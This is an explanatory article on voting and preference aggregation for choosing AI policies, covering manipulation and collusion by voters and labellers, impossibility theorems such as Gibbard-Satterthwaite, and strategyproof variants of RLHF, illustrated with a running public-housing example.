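# Voting on AI policies: resistance to collusion and manipulation, and what fairness can be proved

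## What is put to the vote, and how the vote can be attacked

An AI policy is a rule for how an AI system behaves. It may be a written text, like the lists of principles that chatbot developers publish, or a mathematical function that assigns an action to every situation the system can encounter. The stakeholders, the people and groups the system affects, often want different policies, but they can choose one together. Each submits a ballot or some other statement of preference, and an aggregation rule combines these into a single policy or a lottery over policies. Social choice theory, a field that spans economics, philosophy and computer science, studies such rules.

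Stakeholders who know the voting rule can also try to manipulate it. They can rank the options dishonestly, make secret agreements, vote twice, or propose a new option only to change the result. How well a procedure resists these tactics, and what fairness can still be proved when people use them, depend partly on mathematics and partly on how developers run the votes.

### Nine voters and three housing policies

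Suppose an AI system ranks applicants for public housing, and nine stakeholders must choose its policy. Policy A favours long-term residents, policy B favours the applicants in greatest need, and policy C favours those who pay the operator a fee. The nine have these preferences:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | A | C |
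| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives each option points for its place on each ballot and elects the option with the highest total. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. A gets 4 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 11 points, B gets 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 12, and C gets 2 × 2 = 4. If all nine vote honestly, B wins by one point.

A different rule may pick a different policy from the same ballots. Counting only first places would elect A, with four votes against three and two for the others. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters in which three well-known rules elect three different winners. Whoever picks the rule therefore has some influence over the result before anyone votes.

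### Open votes and hidden ones

In an explicit vote over AI policies, people vote on written rules, and the developer trains the system to follow the winning ones. The usual training method is Constitutional AI, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. People write a list of principles (the constitution), a language model judges candidate answers against them, and the developer uses those judgements to train the final model.

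The vote can also be implicit, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labellers see a prompt with two candidate outputs and pick the better one. The developer fits a reward model, a neural network that scores outputs, so that the ones labellers picked tend to score higher. The developer then trains the language model to produce outputs that score well. Labellers disagree, but a single reward model has to combine their choices. RLHF assumes that one true reward function underlies everyone's answers, and Conitzer and colleagues argue that when the labellers are a mixed group, this amounts to an opaque or flawed way of aggregating preferences.

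An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the hidden rule often resembles the Borda count, even where the designers meant to take no position on how to aggregate. An option's Borda total is the number of pairwise comparisons it wins across all ballots. In the housing example, B beats A on five ballots and C on seven, so its total is 12. A training method that rewards outputs for winning comparisons will tend to reproduce the Borda order. According to *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, direct preference optimisation (a variant of RLHF without a separate reward model) favours the responses that win most often against a randomly drawn alternative. This holds only if the pairs are random draws from the model's own outputs and each labeller's choices fit the assumed statistical model. Real pipelines may oversample long or controversial outputs,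 or give different pairs to different pools of labellers, which lets whoever selects the pairs change the voting rule without changing any answers.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says that one advantage of Constitutional AI is that the public can read and debate a constitution, while the choices of crowdworkers stay opaque. This also matters for resistance to manipulation, because researchers can prove little about an unwritten rule.

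### From the Moral Machine to a research programme

An early and very large attempt to build a vote into a machine began with Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups it should sacrifice. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned 18,254,285 such answers from 1,303,778 voters into a system that can decide new cases. It works in four steps:

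- Collect comparisons. Each outcome is a list of 23 numbers: passengers or pedestrians, legal or illegal crossing, how many women, how many dogs, and so on.
- Learn a model of each voter. The model has one weight per feature, an outcome's score is the weighted sum of its features, and a bigger gap between two scores makes the voter likelier to choose the higher one.
- Average the weights of all 1.3 million voters into one set, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult a million models.
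- When a dilemma comes up, choose the outcome with the highest score under the averaged weights.

Noothigattu and colleagues also proved a theorem about the last step. In their statistical model, the highest-scoring outcome is always among the winners under any voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for moving up on a ballot. The Borda count and plurality both meet these conditions. The rules agree mainly because averaging has already reduced the voters' preferences to one common set of scores with random noise around them. This hides the camps that make rules disagree, such as A's and B's supporters in the housing vote. Averaging can also produce a policy that a sizable minority would have rejected outright.

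On 3,000 test dilemmas, the system's choice matched the Borda winner in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. That Borda winner was itself computed from a sample of the system's voter models, so the figures measure how much accuracy is lost by averaging those models. They do not measure moral correctness, or even how well the models fit the voters. Each real voter made only about 14 comparisons. In simulations with 20 voters, the system picked the right winner 84.3% of the time when each voter made 30 comparisons and 92.4% when each made 100.

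*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) raises a different objection, that the Moral Machine website was meant to describe what people prefer, but the voting system then used the same data to decide what a car should do. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the change of purpose and call their implementation a proof of concept, which no carmaker was committed to using. They also mention a sister project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, in which a few dozen donors, volunteers, employees and recipient organisations answered comparisons about where donated food should go. That setting is much closer to the housing case, because a food pantry has a stake in the answer, unlike a visitor to Moral Machine.

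Conitzer and colleagues made the general case for this work in 2024, after a workshop in Berkeley. They argue that developers who collect human feedback already decide whose judgements to ask for, by what criteria, and how to combine them, so developers should draw on a field that has studied these decisions since the 1950s. Conitzer and colleagues expect this to bring fairer systems, better answers to factual questions and wider acceptance. One of their proposals makes the hidden vote explicit: a jury ranks several outputs for the same prompt, a stated rule merges the rankings, and only the merged ranking is used in training. Researchers can then prove theorems about the merging rule.

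### What developers have asked the public

A vote on AI policies needs rules for who may vote, who may propose options, how to combine the ballots, and how to apply the result to the model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran the best-documented exercise, described in *Collective Constitutional AI*, with Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project.

The voters were a sample of 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers had screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants could propose their own after casting 30 votes. This produced 38,252 votes and 1,127 statements. Moderators kept 275 of the statements, removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and demands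 that a constitution cannot carry out, such as reporting illegal activity.

To combine the votes, the researchers used an algorithm to sort participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other group that agreed. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, just short of their cutoff of 0.723. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 40% in the smaller scores 0.38 and fails, however large the first group is, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* is speaking loosely when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The researchers set the cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as training instructions.

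They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two did about equally well in language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. The vote therefore shaped a research model, but the procedure included no commitment to put that model into a product. Anthropic described the work as "very preliminary efforts".

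OpenAI asked the public to judge examples instead of rules. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four candidate answers to each. OpenAI had selected the prompts and generated the answers. It compared the rankings with those of a model that applied the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, and found agreement about 80% of the time. Where the two diverged, a researcher or a reasoning model drafted changes to the Spec. OpenAI then reviewed the changes internally, adopting some, deferring others and setting others aside. The public's input was therefore advisory, and OpenAI did not ask participants to confirm the final drafts.

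The 2026 documents leave the final decision with the companies. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group of staff from across the company approves it, with public feedback as one input among several, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anthropic overhauled Claude's constitution in January, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a critique on the California Law Review's website, objects that this constitution ranks Anthropic above operators and users and so makes clear that Anthropic decides.

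*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, June 2026) proposes tying federal contracts to a vote. Every two years, a council of 100 randomly selected citizens would choose three constitutions. Developers could refuse to follow any of them, but only models that adhere to one would be eligible for federal contracts. AI labs, research organisations and members of the public with 100,000 electronic signatures could submit candidate constitutions. Because contracts would depend on the result, there would be far more reason to manipulate this vote than a survey.

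### Four attacks

B wins the housing vote by only one point, so the result is easy to overturn. Each attack below helps A's supporters, and all totals are in Borda points.

| What happens | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All nine vote honestly | 11 | 12 | 4 |
| One supporter of A reports A, C, B | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Two supporters of A agree to report A, C, B | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Two false accounts add ballots A, B, C | 15 | 14 | 4 |
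| Someone adds policy A′, which every voter ranks just below A | 20 | 17 | 6 |

Misreporting is the simplest attack. If one supporter of A moves B from second place to last, B loses a point and the vote is tied. Misreporting also works on feedback. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, a labeller thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. The labeller reports 0 instead of 3, which lowers the average from 5 to 4. Changing the voting rule does not solve the problem, because with three or more options, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting under every reasonable rule.

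Collusion is agreed, usually concealed, joint action by some participants for their own benefit. Two supporters of A who coordinate win outright where one acting alone got a tie. Having many participants does not protect a vote against collusion. Noothigattu and colleagues expect the careless answers of Moral Machine visitors to cancel out in the average, which is plausible for carelessness, but coordinated answers all err in the same direction, so averaging does not remove them. The two-group score in Collective Constitutional AI may also be vulnerable. If a bloc votes so distinctively that the algorithm treats it as a separate opinion group, its low agreement is multiplied into the score of every statement it dislikes and pulls that score down.

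Attackers can use false identities to get around limits on who may vote. This is a serious threat when anybody can open an account, but not when people vote by raising their hands in a room. A survey company's panel, like the one Huang and colleagues used, is harder to fill with false identities than an open website. In Frazier's scheme, the council looks safe because officials would select its members at random, but the 100,000 electronic signatures are an obvious target.

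A strategic proposal can change the result without changing the voters or their opinions. For example, policy A′ might be A with one clumsy clause added. Nobody ranks A′ first and it gets only 11 points, but adding it makes A win. On each of the four ballots that read A, B, C, A′ is ranked between A and B, which widens A's lead over B from one point to two. On each of the other five ballots, B's lead over A stays at one point. Moderators who merge near-duplicates, as Huang and colleagues did, would probably catch A′. But merging also gives moderators power over what is put to the vote, and in that exercise about three quarters of the public's statements never reached the final list.

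### What "provably fair" means

Calling a procedure provably fair means claiming that a theorem shows it has a stated property whenever stated assumptions hold. The relevant properties are listed below.

- Equal treatment of voters: if two voters swap ballots, the result stays the same.
- Respect for unanimity: if every voter prefers one policy to another, the rule does not choose the other.
- Proportionality: a group's influence on the outcome matches its share of the participants.
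- A welfare floor: the chosen policy pushes no participant below a set level of benefit.

The Borda count treats voters equally, because swapping two ballots leaves every total unchanged. It also satisfies unanimity. If everyone ranks X above Y, X earns at least one more point than Y on every ballot, so Y cannot win.

Both proofs are about ballots, though, and apply to people's actual preferences only if the ballots are honest. Suppose that A's four supporters all move B to last place, and B's three supporters, expecting this, move A to last place. A and B then get 8 points each, and C wins with 11. The housing system therefore favours applicants who pay the fee, even though seven of the nine voters like that policy least and the Borda count still satisfies both theorems.

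## When honest voting is always the best strategy

C won the last housing vote because A's and B's supporters each moved the other camp's policy to last place. A strategyproof rule, under which no single participant can ever gain by misreporting, would have given them no reason to do this. Such rules exist, but each has a drawback that matters for a vote on AI policies.

### Strategyproofness and three weaker guarantees

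Suppose a rule f turns everyone's rankings into one winner. Let P be a voter's true ranking, P′ any false one, and Q the ballots of all the other voters. The rule is strategyproof if every voter likes f(P, Q) at least as much as f(P′, Q), for every possible P, P′ and Q. Since Q can be anything, voters don't need to guess how others will vote or whether they are honest.

A voting rule fails this test if there is even one counterexample. The Borda count fails it in the housing vote, where a single supporter of A can turn B's win into a tie. Three weaker guarantees are common. To compare them, suppose this supporter values policy A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0.

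- Honesty is an equilibrium if nobody gains by being the only one to lie. This depends on what the voters actually want and on details such as tie-breaking. If a coin toss settles ties, honesty is not an equilibrium in the housing vote, because A's supporter prefers an even chance of A to a certain B. If ties go to B, it is one, though two supporters of A can still win by lying together. A rule that makes honesty an equilibrium for every possible set of preferences is strategyproof.
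- Honesty is best on average if it gives each voter the highest expected benefit, given that voter's beliefs about the other ballots. Suppose A's supporter thinks that moving B to last place has a 10% chance of changing the winner from B to A (a gain of 4) and a 10% chance of changing it from B to C (a loss of 6). Lying then costs 0.2 points on average. A leaked poll showing that C cannot win would make lying profitable again.
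- Gains are bounded if no lie earns anyone more than some small amount ε. With a coin toss for ties, A's supporter gets 8 points on average by lying and 6 by being honest, so here ε is at least 2. A bound like this discourages lying only if lying costs the voter more than ε in effort or risk.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, independently proved that almost no rule is strategyproof. Their theorem has four premises:

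- The rule always picks exactly one winner, and chance plays no part.
- At least three options can win.
- Voters may have any ranking of the options.
- The rule is strategyproof.

It follows that the rule is a dictatorship: one fixed voter always gets their favourite among the options that can win.

*Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) gives a short proof for the case where every option can win. X, Y and Z stand for three of the options.

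1. A winner keeps winning unless some option overtakes it on a ballot. Suppose X wins, and one voter then changes their ballot without moving anything from below X to above it. Could the winner change to Y? If Y was above X on the old ballot, a voter who truly held the old ranking would gain by submitting the new one. If X was above Y on the old ballot, it still is on the new one, so a voter who truly held the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one. Neither can happen under a strategyproof rule, so X still wins. This property is monotonicity.
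2. A unanimous favourite wins. Some set of ballots elects X, because every option can win. Move X to the top of all of them and reorder the other options in any way. By step 1, X still wins.
3. One voter tips the result. Start with ballots that all have X first and Y last, so that X wins. Go through the voters one by one and raise Y to the top of each ballot. By step 1, the winner can change only when Y passes X, and then only to Y. At the end everyone has Y first and Y wins, so the change happens at some particular voter's ballot. Call this voter the pivot.
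4. The pivot can elect X alone. Go back to the moment just before the change, when the pivot still has X first and Y second. Reny uses step 1 to show that X still wins if the voters before the pivot move X to last place and the voters after the pivot move it to second-last, just above Y. Now place Z above Y on every ballot, without moving Z past X on any of them, and X still wins. Then let the voters after the pivot swap X and Y, so that everyone except the pivot has X last. By step 1, the winner is X or Y. If it were Y, then Y would still win after every voter raised Z to the top, which contradicts step 2. So X wins.
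5. The pivot is a dictator. The other voters already have X last, so no further change to their ballots can hurt it, and X wins whenever the pivot ranks it first. The same argument gives every option a voter who can elect it alone. These must all be the same person, since two different people could rank different options first and only one option can win.

Nipkow's *Social Choice Theory in HOL* (2009) formal
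ised the theorem so that a computer could check the proof, and discussed gaps he found in the literature.

Changing the kind of ballot does not help, because Gibbard proved his result for any procedure that doesn't use chance, whatever the participants submit, including rankings, approvals, or marks out of ten like those in the labelling example. If such a procedure has three or more possible results and no dictator, someone will sometimes have no action that is best regardless of what the others do.

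Treating voters equally rules out a dictator, so a fair vote on AI policies can be strategyproof only if one of the other premises does not hold.

### Two options, or several winners

With only two options, majority vote is strategyproof. A ballot can only help the option it names, so nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. If the housing vote offers only A and B, B wins by five votes to four, and none of A's supporters can make A win by changing only their own vote.

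But someone has to choose the two options. If the operator leaves out B instead of C, A beats C by seven votes to two, so the operator can make A win without changing any ballots. Letting the voters choose the finalists in a first round does not solve this, because the theorem applies to the two rounds together, which can still produce any of three winners. Majority vote is therefore safest when the question has only two answers to begin with, such as whether to adopt a proposed amendment or keep the current text.

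A rule could also return several winners and leave the final choice open. The Duggan-Schwartz theorem covers such rules when there are three or more options. If a rule treats voters equally and any option can be the sole winner on some set of ballots, then either the winners always include every voter's first choice, or some voter can gain by lying. A voter gains by getting a set of winners they prefer, whether they are an optimist who judges a set by its best member or a pessimist who judges it by its worst. In the housing vote, each of the three policies is some voter's first choice, so a set that includes every first choice would contain all three, and the developer would still have to pick one.

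### Options on a line

The theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order, but on some questions only certain rankings are likely. Suppose five stakeholders must decide what share of vacant flats the system reserves for long-term residents. Their ideal shares are 10%, 20%, 40%, 70% and 90%. Their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person likes a share less the further it lies from their ideal in either direction.

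The median rule, which the economist Hervé Moulin analysed in 1980, adopts the middle reported ideal, here 40%. The person who wants 70% would like a higher result, but reporting 100% leaves 40% in the middle, and reporting less than 40% lowers the result. The same reasoning applies to everyone else, so the rule is strategyproof. Averaging the five reports is not strategyproof, because the person who wants 70% can raise the average from an honest 46% to 52% by reporting 100%.

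The nine housing voters also have single-peaked preferences if the policies are ordered A, B, C, because none of them ranks the middle policy last. Four favour A, three favour B and two favour C, so the median favourite, the fifth of the nine, is B. Moving B to last place no longer helps a supporter of A, because the median rule uses only voters' favourites.

This is partly luck, though, since there is no obvious scale on which need falls between length of residence and payment. Some long-term residents might prefer the fee to an allocation by need, and rank the policies A, C, B. Suppose one of them is among nine voters, of whom four favour A, one favours B and four favour C. The median is B, this voter's last choice. If the voter names C as their favourite instead of A, the median becomes C, their second choice.

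Preferences over AI policies are most likely to be single-peaked when the policies differ in one number and people broadly agree on what it does. For example, the number could be the weight the housing system gives to need, or how confident the system must be to decide a case without passing it to a human official. Even then, some people may like the middle option least. For example, someone may want a chatbot to either answer medical questions completely or firmly refer people to a doctor, and think a partial answer is the most dangerous option.

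Whole constitutions are much harder to place on a line. The public constitution from Collective Constitutional AI had 95 distinct ideas, and people can agree on some and disagree on others in countless combinations. If a policy consists of several numbers, a developer could take the median of each one separately. That is strategyproof if everyone's preferences are single-peaked on each number and nobody's ideal for one number depends on the others. In housing, it may well depend on them, because a person might accept a large reserved share for long-term residents only if "long-term" means two years, not twenty. For one standard family of preferences, in which benefit falls with the square of the distance from the ideal, allowing even slight dependence of this kind means that any strategyproof rule that always adopts a unanimous ideal is a dictatorship. The median rule is therefore best suited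 to adjusting single settings after people have agreed on the rest of the policy.

### Letting chance decide

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, worked out what is possible when a rule turns ranked ballots into a lottery over the options. He calls such a rule strategyproof if a voter can never raise their expected benefit by lying about their ranking, for any numerical values of the options that fit their true ranking.

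He proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind amounts to a random draw among simple rules, in each of which either only one voter's ballot counts or only two options can win. He calls all three of his examples unattractive. Two are the rules below, and the third uses a coin toss to choose between them.

- Random dictatorship: draw one ballot from a hat and adopt its first choice. If someone else's ballot comes up, yours has no effect, and if yours comes up, you get whatever you put first. Lying can only hurt you.
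- Random pair: draw two options from a hat and hold a majority vote between them, using the ballots that people have already cast.

The honest housing ballots give these chances:

| Rule | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random dictatorship | 4/9 | 3/9 | 2/9 |
| Random pair | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

Random dictatorship has a 22% chance of selecting policy C, which favours applicants who pay the fee, although seven of the nine voters rank it last. The random pair never selects C, because C loses to both of the other policies, but it does not respect unanimity. If all nine voters ranked the policies A, B, C and the draw left out A, then B would win even though everyone prefers A.

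Gibbard shows that this is unavoidable with three or more options. If a strategyproof rule never gives a chance to an option that everyone ranks below some other option, it must be a lottery over dictators. This condition excludes rules restricted to two options, Y and Z, because they have to elect one of them even when everybody prefers X to both. If the rule must also treat voters equally, only random dictatorship with equal odds remains.

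A developer who fears the fee-based policy more than an occasional second-best result could still reasonably choose the random pair when there are only three policies. With twenty policies, the random pair is a poor choice, because even a policy that everyone ranks first would be drawn only 10% of the time.

Random dictatorship also never chooses a compromise that nobody ranks first, even when everyone would prefer it to the lottery. Suppose that four voters want A and five want C, that each values their favourite at 10 and the other group's favourite at 0, and that all nine value B at 7. Random dictatorship gives each of A's supporters 4.4 points on average and each of C's supporters 5.6, so everyone would rather have B for certain. Gibbard proves that a strategyproof rule for three or more options can avoid all such cases only by making one voter a permanent dictator.

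In *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, Barbera (1977) proved that a voting rule that satisfies a unanimity condition and leaves only a little to chance is still either manipulable or dictatorial.

Ties on ballots are another problem, and they are likely when people compare long policy texts they can barely tell apart. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no version of random dictatorship for ballots with ties is both strategyproof and efficient, even under a much weaker definition of strategyproofness. Efficient here means that no other lottery would give some voters better odds and nobody worse odds.

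### Making manipulation hard to compute

A rule that voters can manipulate in principle may still be safe if they cannot work out how. *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) presents a voting rule whose winner is easy to compute but for which finding a false ballot that gets the voter a better result is NP-complete, even if the voter knows everyone else's preferences. No known method solves every large case of such a problem in a reasonable time. Bartholdi and colleagues also point out that many standard rules lack this protection. Bartholdi and James Orlin later proved a similar hardness result for single transferable vote, a rule used in real elections.

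This kind of hardness arises only when there are many options. With three policies, there are only six possible ballots, so a voter can try them all. With ten, there are 3,628,800, which a computer can still check easily. Even with many options, NP-completeness concerns only the worst cases, so the case a voter actually faces may be easy.

In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) studied how often a random lie helps the voter who tells it. They assume that every voter's ranking is random, with all rankings equally likely, and that one voter replaces theirs with another random ranking. Let ε be the smallest share of results that would have to change for the rule to have a dictator or only two possible winners. The chance that the lie succeeds, summed over all voters, is at least a constant times ε⁶. If the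 rule also treats all options alike, the bound improves to a constant times ε². Cases where a lie works are therefore not rare enough to ignore.

With three options this has no bearing on computational hardness, but later theorems cover more options. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, in *The Geometry of Manipulation* (2009), proved a similar result for four or more options under rules that treat options alike. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed that condition. They also show that a voter can sometimes find a successful manipulation just by reordering four neighbouring options on one ballot. With 20 options there are 17 such groups and 24 orders for each, so a voter has at most 408 ballots to try, out of more than two quintillion.

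The guaranteed success rate is extremely small. For n voters and k options, Mossel and Rácz prove that at least ε¹⁵/(10³⁹n⁶⁷k¹⁶⁶) of all possible sets of rankings are manipulable. For nine voters and three options, that is less than one in 10¹⁸², even with ε at its maximum of 1. They did not try to optimise this figure, and the true share can be far larger. They show that the share does not shrink exponentially as voters and options are added, so manipulations cannot all be hard to find.

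Friedgut and colleagues give reasons not to dismiss the defence altogether. Real preferences are not uniformly random, and perhaps only a few voters can ever gain by lying. Under plurality, the share of cases in which any single voter can gain also falls as the number of voters grows, at least as fast as one over the square root of that number. In a survey of 1,000 people, a lone liar will rarely change the result, and collusion is the greater danger.

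A single dishonest voter has more influence in a small group. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained over 100,000 neural networks to submit rankings that would get a voter a better result than honest voting, in simulated votes with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 options. Each network received one voter's true values for the options and incomplete information about the other voters, such as how many ranked each option first or which option would win an honest vote, and then chose a ranking to submit. The experiment covered eight voting rules, six kinds of information and 26 network sizes. It varied the size on the assumption that a task is harder if only a larger network can learn it.

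The networks learned to manipulate the Borda count very well. They did much worse against instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first-place votes. A voter with full information could still gain quite a lot by manipulating instant runoff. Minimax and Split Cycle were the most resistant rules overall. If one option beats every other in head-to-head votes, as B does in the housing vote, both rules always elect it.

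Cheap AI assistance probably weakens what remains of the defence. Without special training, a general-purpose assistant that can write code can generate many sets of ballots that fit what the voter knows, try every possible ranking against them (720 with six options) and recommend the one that gives the voter the best average result. Holliday and colleagues mention this approach but warn that generating enough matching ballots may be impractical when the information is detailed. Once somebody has written such a program, every voter can use it.

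For a voter who wants to manipulate the result, not knowing how others will vote is harder to overcome than a lack of skill. The results for instant runoff suggest that this lack of information protected the vote even when someone could have gained by lying. Organisers can help by keeping interim results secret, but secrecy will give less protection among the nine housing stakeholders, who may have argued about the policies for months and already know roughly how everyone will vote.

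## Honest feedback for a policy that is learned

Labellers in RLHF compare pairs of outputs rather than filling in a ballot. A labeller who understands how the developer uses the answers can still try to change the policy by giving false ones. Honesty is harder to guarantee here than in an ordinary vote, because the developer has to estimate people's preferences from a limited number of noisy comparisons.

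### How comparisons become a Borda count

Suppose the nine housing stakeholders act as labellers, and each compares A with B, A with C, and B with C. If all are honest, A wins 11 comparisons, B wins 12 and C wins 4. These are the Borda totals from the housing vote.

The reward model gives each policy a score r. It usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which a labeller prefers X to Y with probability e^r(X) / (e^r(X) + e^r(Y)). Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the labellers' actual answers most probable. At the best fit, each policy's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Every policy here met the same opponents equally often, so B, which has the most wins, gets the highest score.

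Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that standard RLHF implicitly follows the Borda count in this way when labellers differ. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can give labellers a reason to lie. In the housing case, a supporter of A answers honestly about A and lies only by saying that C is better than B. One such lie ties A with B, and two put A ahead, as in the housing vote.

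### One labeller who exaggerates

Kleine Buening and colleagues study labellers who care about the final policy. They assume a known list of features describes every action the system can take. Each labeller has a private weight for each feature, and the labeller's benefit from an action is the weighted sum of its features. Labellers answer comparisons with some randomness, but they pick the better action more reliably when it benefits them much more than the other. A labeller lies by answering as someone with different weights would. Strategyproofness means the same as in a vote, except that the liar's benefit is averaged over these random answers.

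The paper's simplest example has two labellers, two features and two actions. In housing terms, one feature might measure how much an action helps long-term residents and the other how much it helps people in need. One labeller advocates for residents, with true weights (1, 0), and the other for people in need, with true weights (0, 1). The system can take a mixed action or put residents first.

| | Mixed | Residents first |
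| --- | --- | --- |
| Features | (1/2, 1/2) | (3/4, 0) |
| Benefit to the residents' advocate | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Benefit to the needs advocate | 0.5 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 0.75 |
| Residents' advocate's benefit under false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total that the method sees after the lie | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A method that maximises total benefit picks the mixed action if both advocates are honest. If the residents' advocate pretends to dislike any help for people in need, the method picks the other action. The lie raises that advocate's benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the true total from 1 to 0.75.

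Maximising the benefit of the worst-off labeller, as in the MaxMin-RLHF method that Souradip Chakraborty and others proposed in 2024, does not stop labellers from gaining by misreporting. Suppose someone who weights both features at 1/2 replaces the needs advocate. The mixed action gives both labellers 0.5, while putting residents first gives the new labeller only 0.375, so MaxMin-RLHF picks the mixed action. But if the residents' advocate again reports (1, −1), the mixed action appears to give that advocate 0, and MaxMin-RLHF puts residents first.

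The damage can be much greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which a labeller exploits a feature that nobody values. With nine labellers, for example, eight could put a weight of 1 on feature one, and the ninth a weight of 1 on feature two. Action P scores 0.9999 on feature one, for a total benefit of 7.9992. Action Q scores 0.01 on feature two and 0.99995 on feature three, which nobody values, for a total benefit of 0.01. If the ninth labeller instead claims a weight of 8 on feature three, Q appears to be worth 7.9996, just more than P, so the method picks Q. The ninth labeller gains 0.01, and the other eight each lose 0.9999, their entire benefit.

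A developer could stop this attack by capping the length of everyone's weight vector at 1, but honesty still would not be the best strategy. In the housing example, the residents' advocate could shrink the false weights to (0.71, −0.71), which have length 1, and putting residents first would still win by 0.53 to 0.50.

### Why strategyproofness can cost so much

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can both remove the incentive to lie (that is, be strategyproof) and always find the policy with the highest total benefit. With k labellers, such a method cannot guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total, or about 11% for nine labellers, even with unlimited data.

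The proof turns a learning problem into a vote. It uses a single situation with many possible actions and gives each action its own feature, so that labellers can rank the actions in any order. Each labeller values their favourite action at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and everything else at almost 0. Any strategyproof learning method then works as a strategyproof voting rule, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies. If the method does not use chance, it must either always follow one labeller's ranking or always choose between the same two actions.

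- Suppose it always obeys one labeller. That person's favourite may be everyone else's last choice, while their second choice is everyone else's favourite. With nine labellers, the method picks an action worth about 1 in total and passes over one worth almost 9.
- Suppose it always chooses between the same two actions. All nine labellers may rank both of them near the bottom, and then the total is close to 0.

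For methods that use chance, the proof relies on Gibbard's 1978 theorem that a strategyproof lottery must be a mixture of rules that each either obey one labeller or are restricted to two actions. Suppose each of the nine labellers has a different favourite, but they all have the same second choice. This compromise is worth almost 9 in total, and any other action is worth about 1. A rule that obeys one labeller never picks the compromise. A rule restricted to two actions might, but if enough actions could have been the compromise, at least one of them has almost no chance of being picked. If that action is the compromise, the expected total is about 1.

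According to the abstract of the conference version, any strategyproof method "must perform k-times worse" than the best policy in the worst case. But if all the labellers want the same thing, a strategyproof method can give it to them and lose nothing.

### A median of estimated weights

With extra assumptions, Kleine Buening and colleagues can do much better. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, adapts the median rule to learned preferences. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes a labeller's answers most probable.) It has five steps:

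1. Estimate each labeller's weights separately, from that labeller's own comparisons.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that is very likely to contain the weights the labeller reported. The more comparisons there are, the smaller the region.
3. Pick one set of weights from every labeller's region and take the median for each feature. Do this for every possible way of picking, and collect all the resulting medians.
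4. Judge each policy by the lowest benefit it would give under any of these medians.
5. Adopt the policy for which this lowest benefit is greatest.

The pessimism in steps 4 and 5 guards against policies that look good only because there is little data about them, and the median guards against exaggerated feedback.

Suppose the developer knows the reported weights exactly, and a policy can set each feature anywhere between −1 and 1, independently of the others. The best policy for the median weights then sets a feature to 1 if its median weight is positive and to −1 if it is negative, so only the sign of the median matters. If a labeller truly wants more of some feature and the median is positive, they already have what they want. If the median is negative, their own positive weight is already above it, so reporting a larger one would not change it. Reporting a negative weight could only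 hurt them. Honest reporting is therefore best for every feature, whatever the others report.

The method's strongest assumption is that a policy can set each feature independently. The average feature values that policies can reach must fill a hyperrectangle, a box with any number of dimensions. Real choices often involve trade-offs between features. For example, with a fixed number of vacant flats, giving more to long-term residents leaves fewer for people in greatest need, so no policy can achieve the maximum for both.

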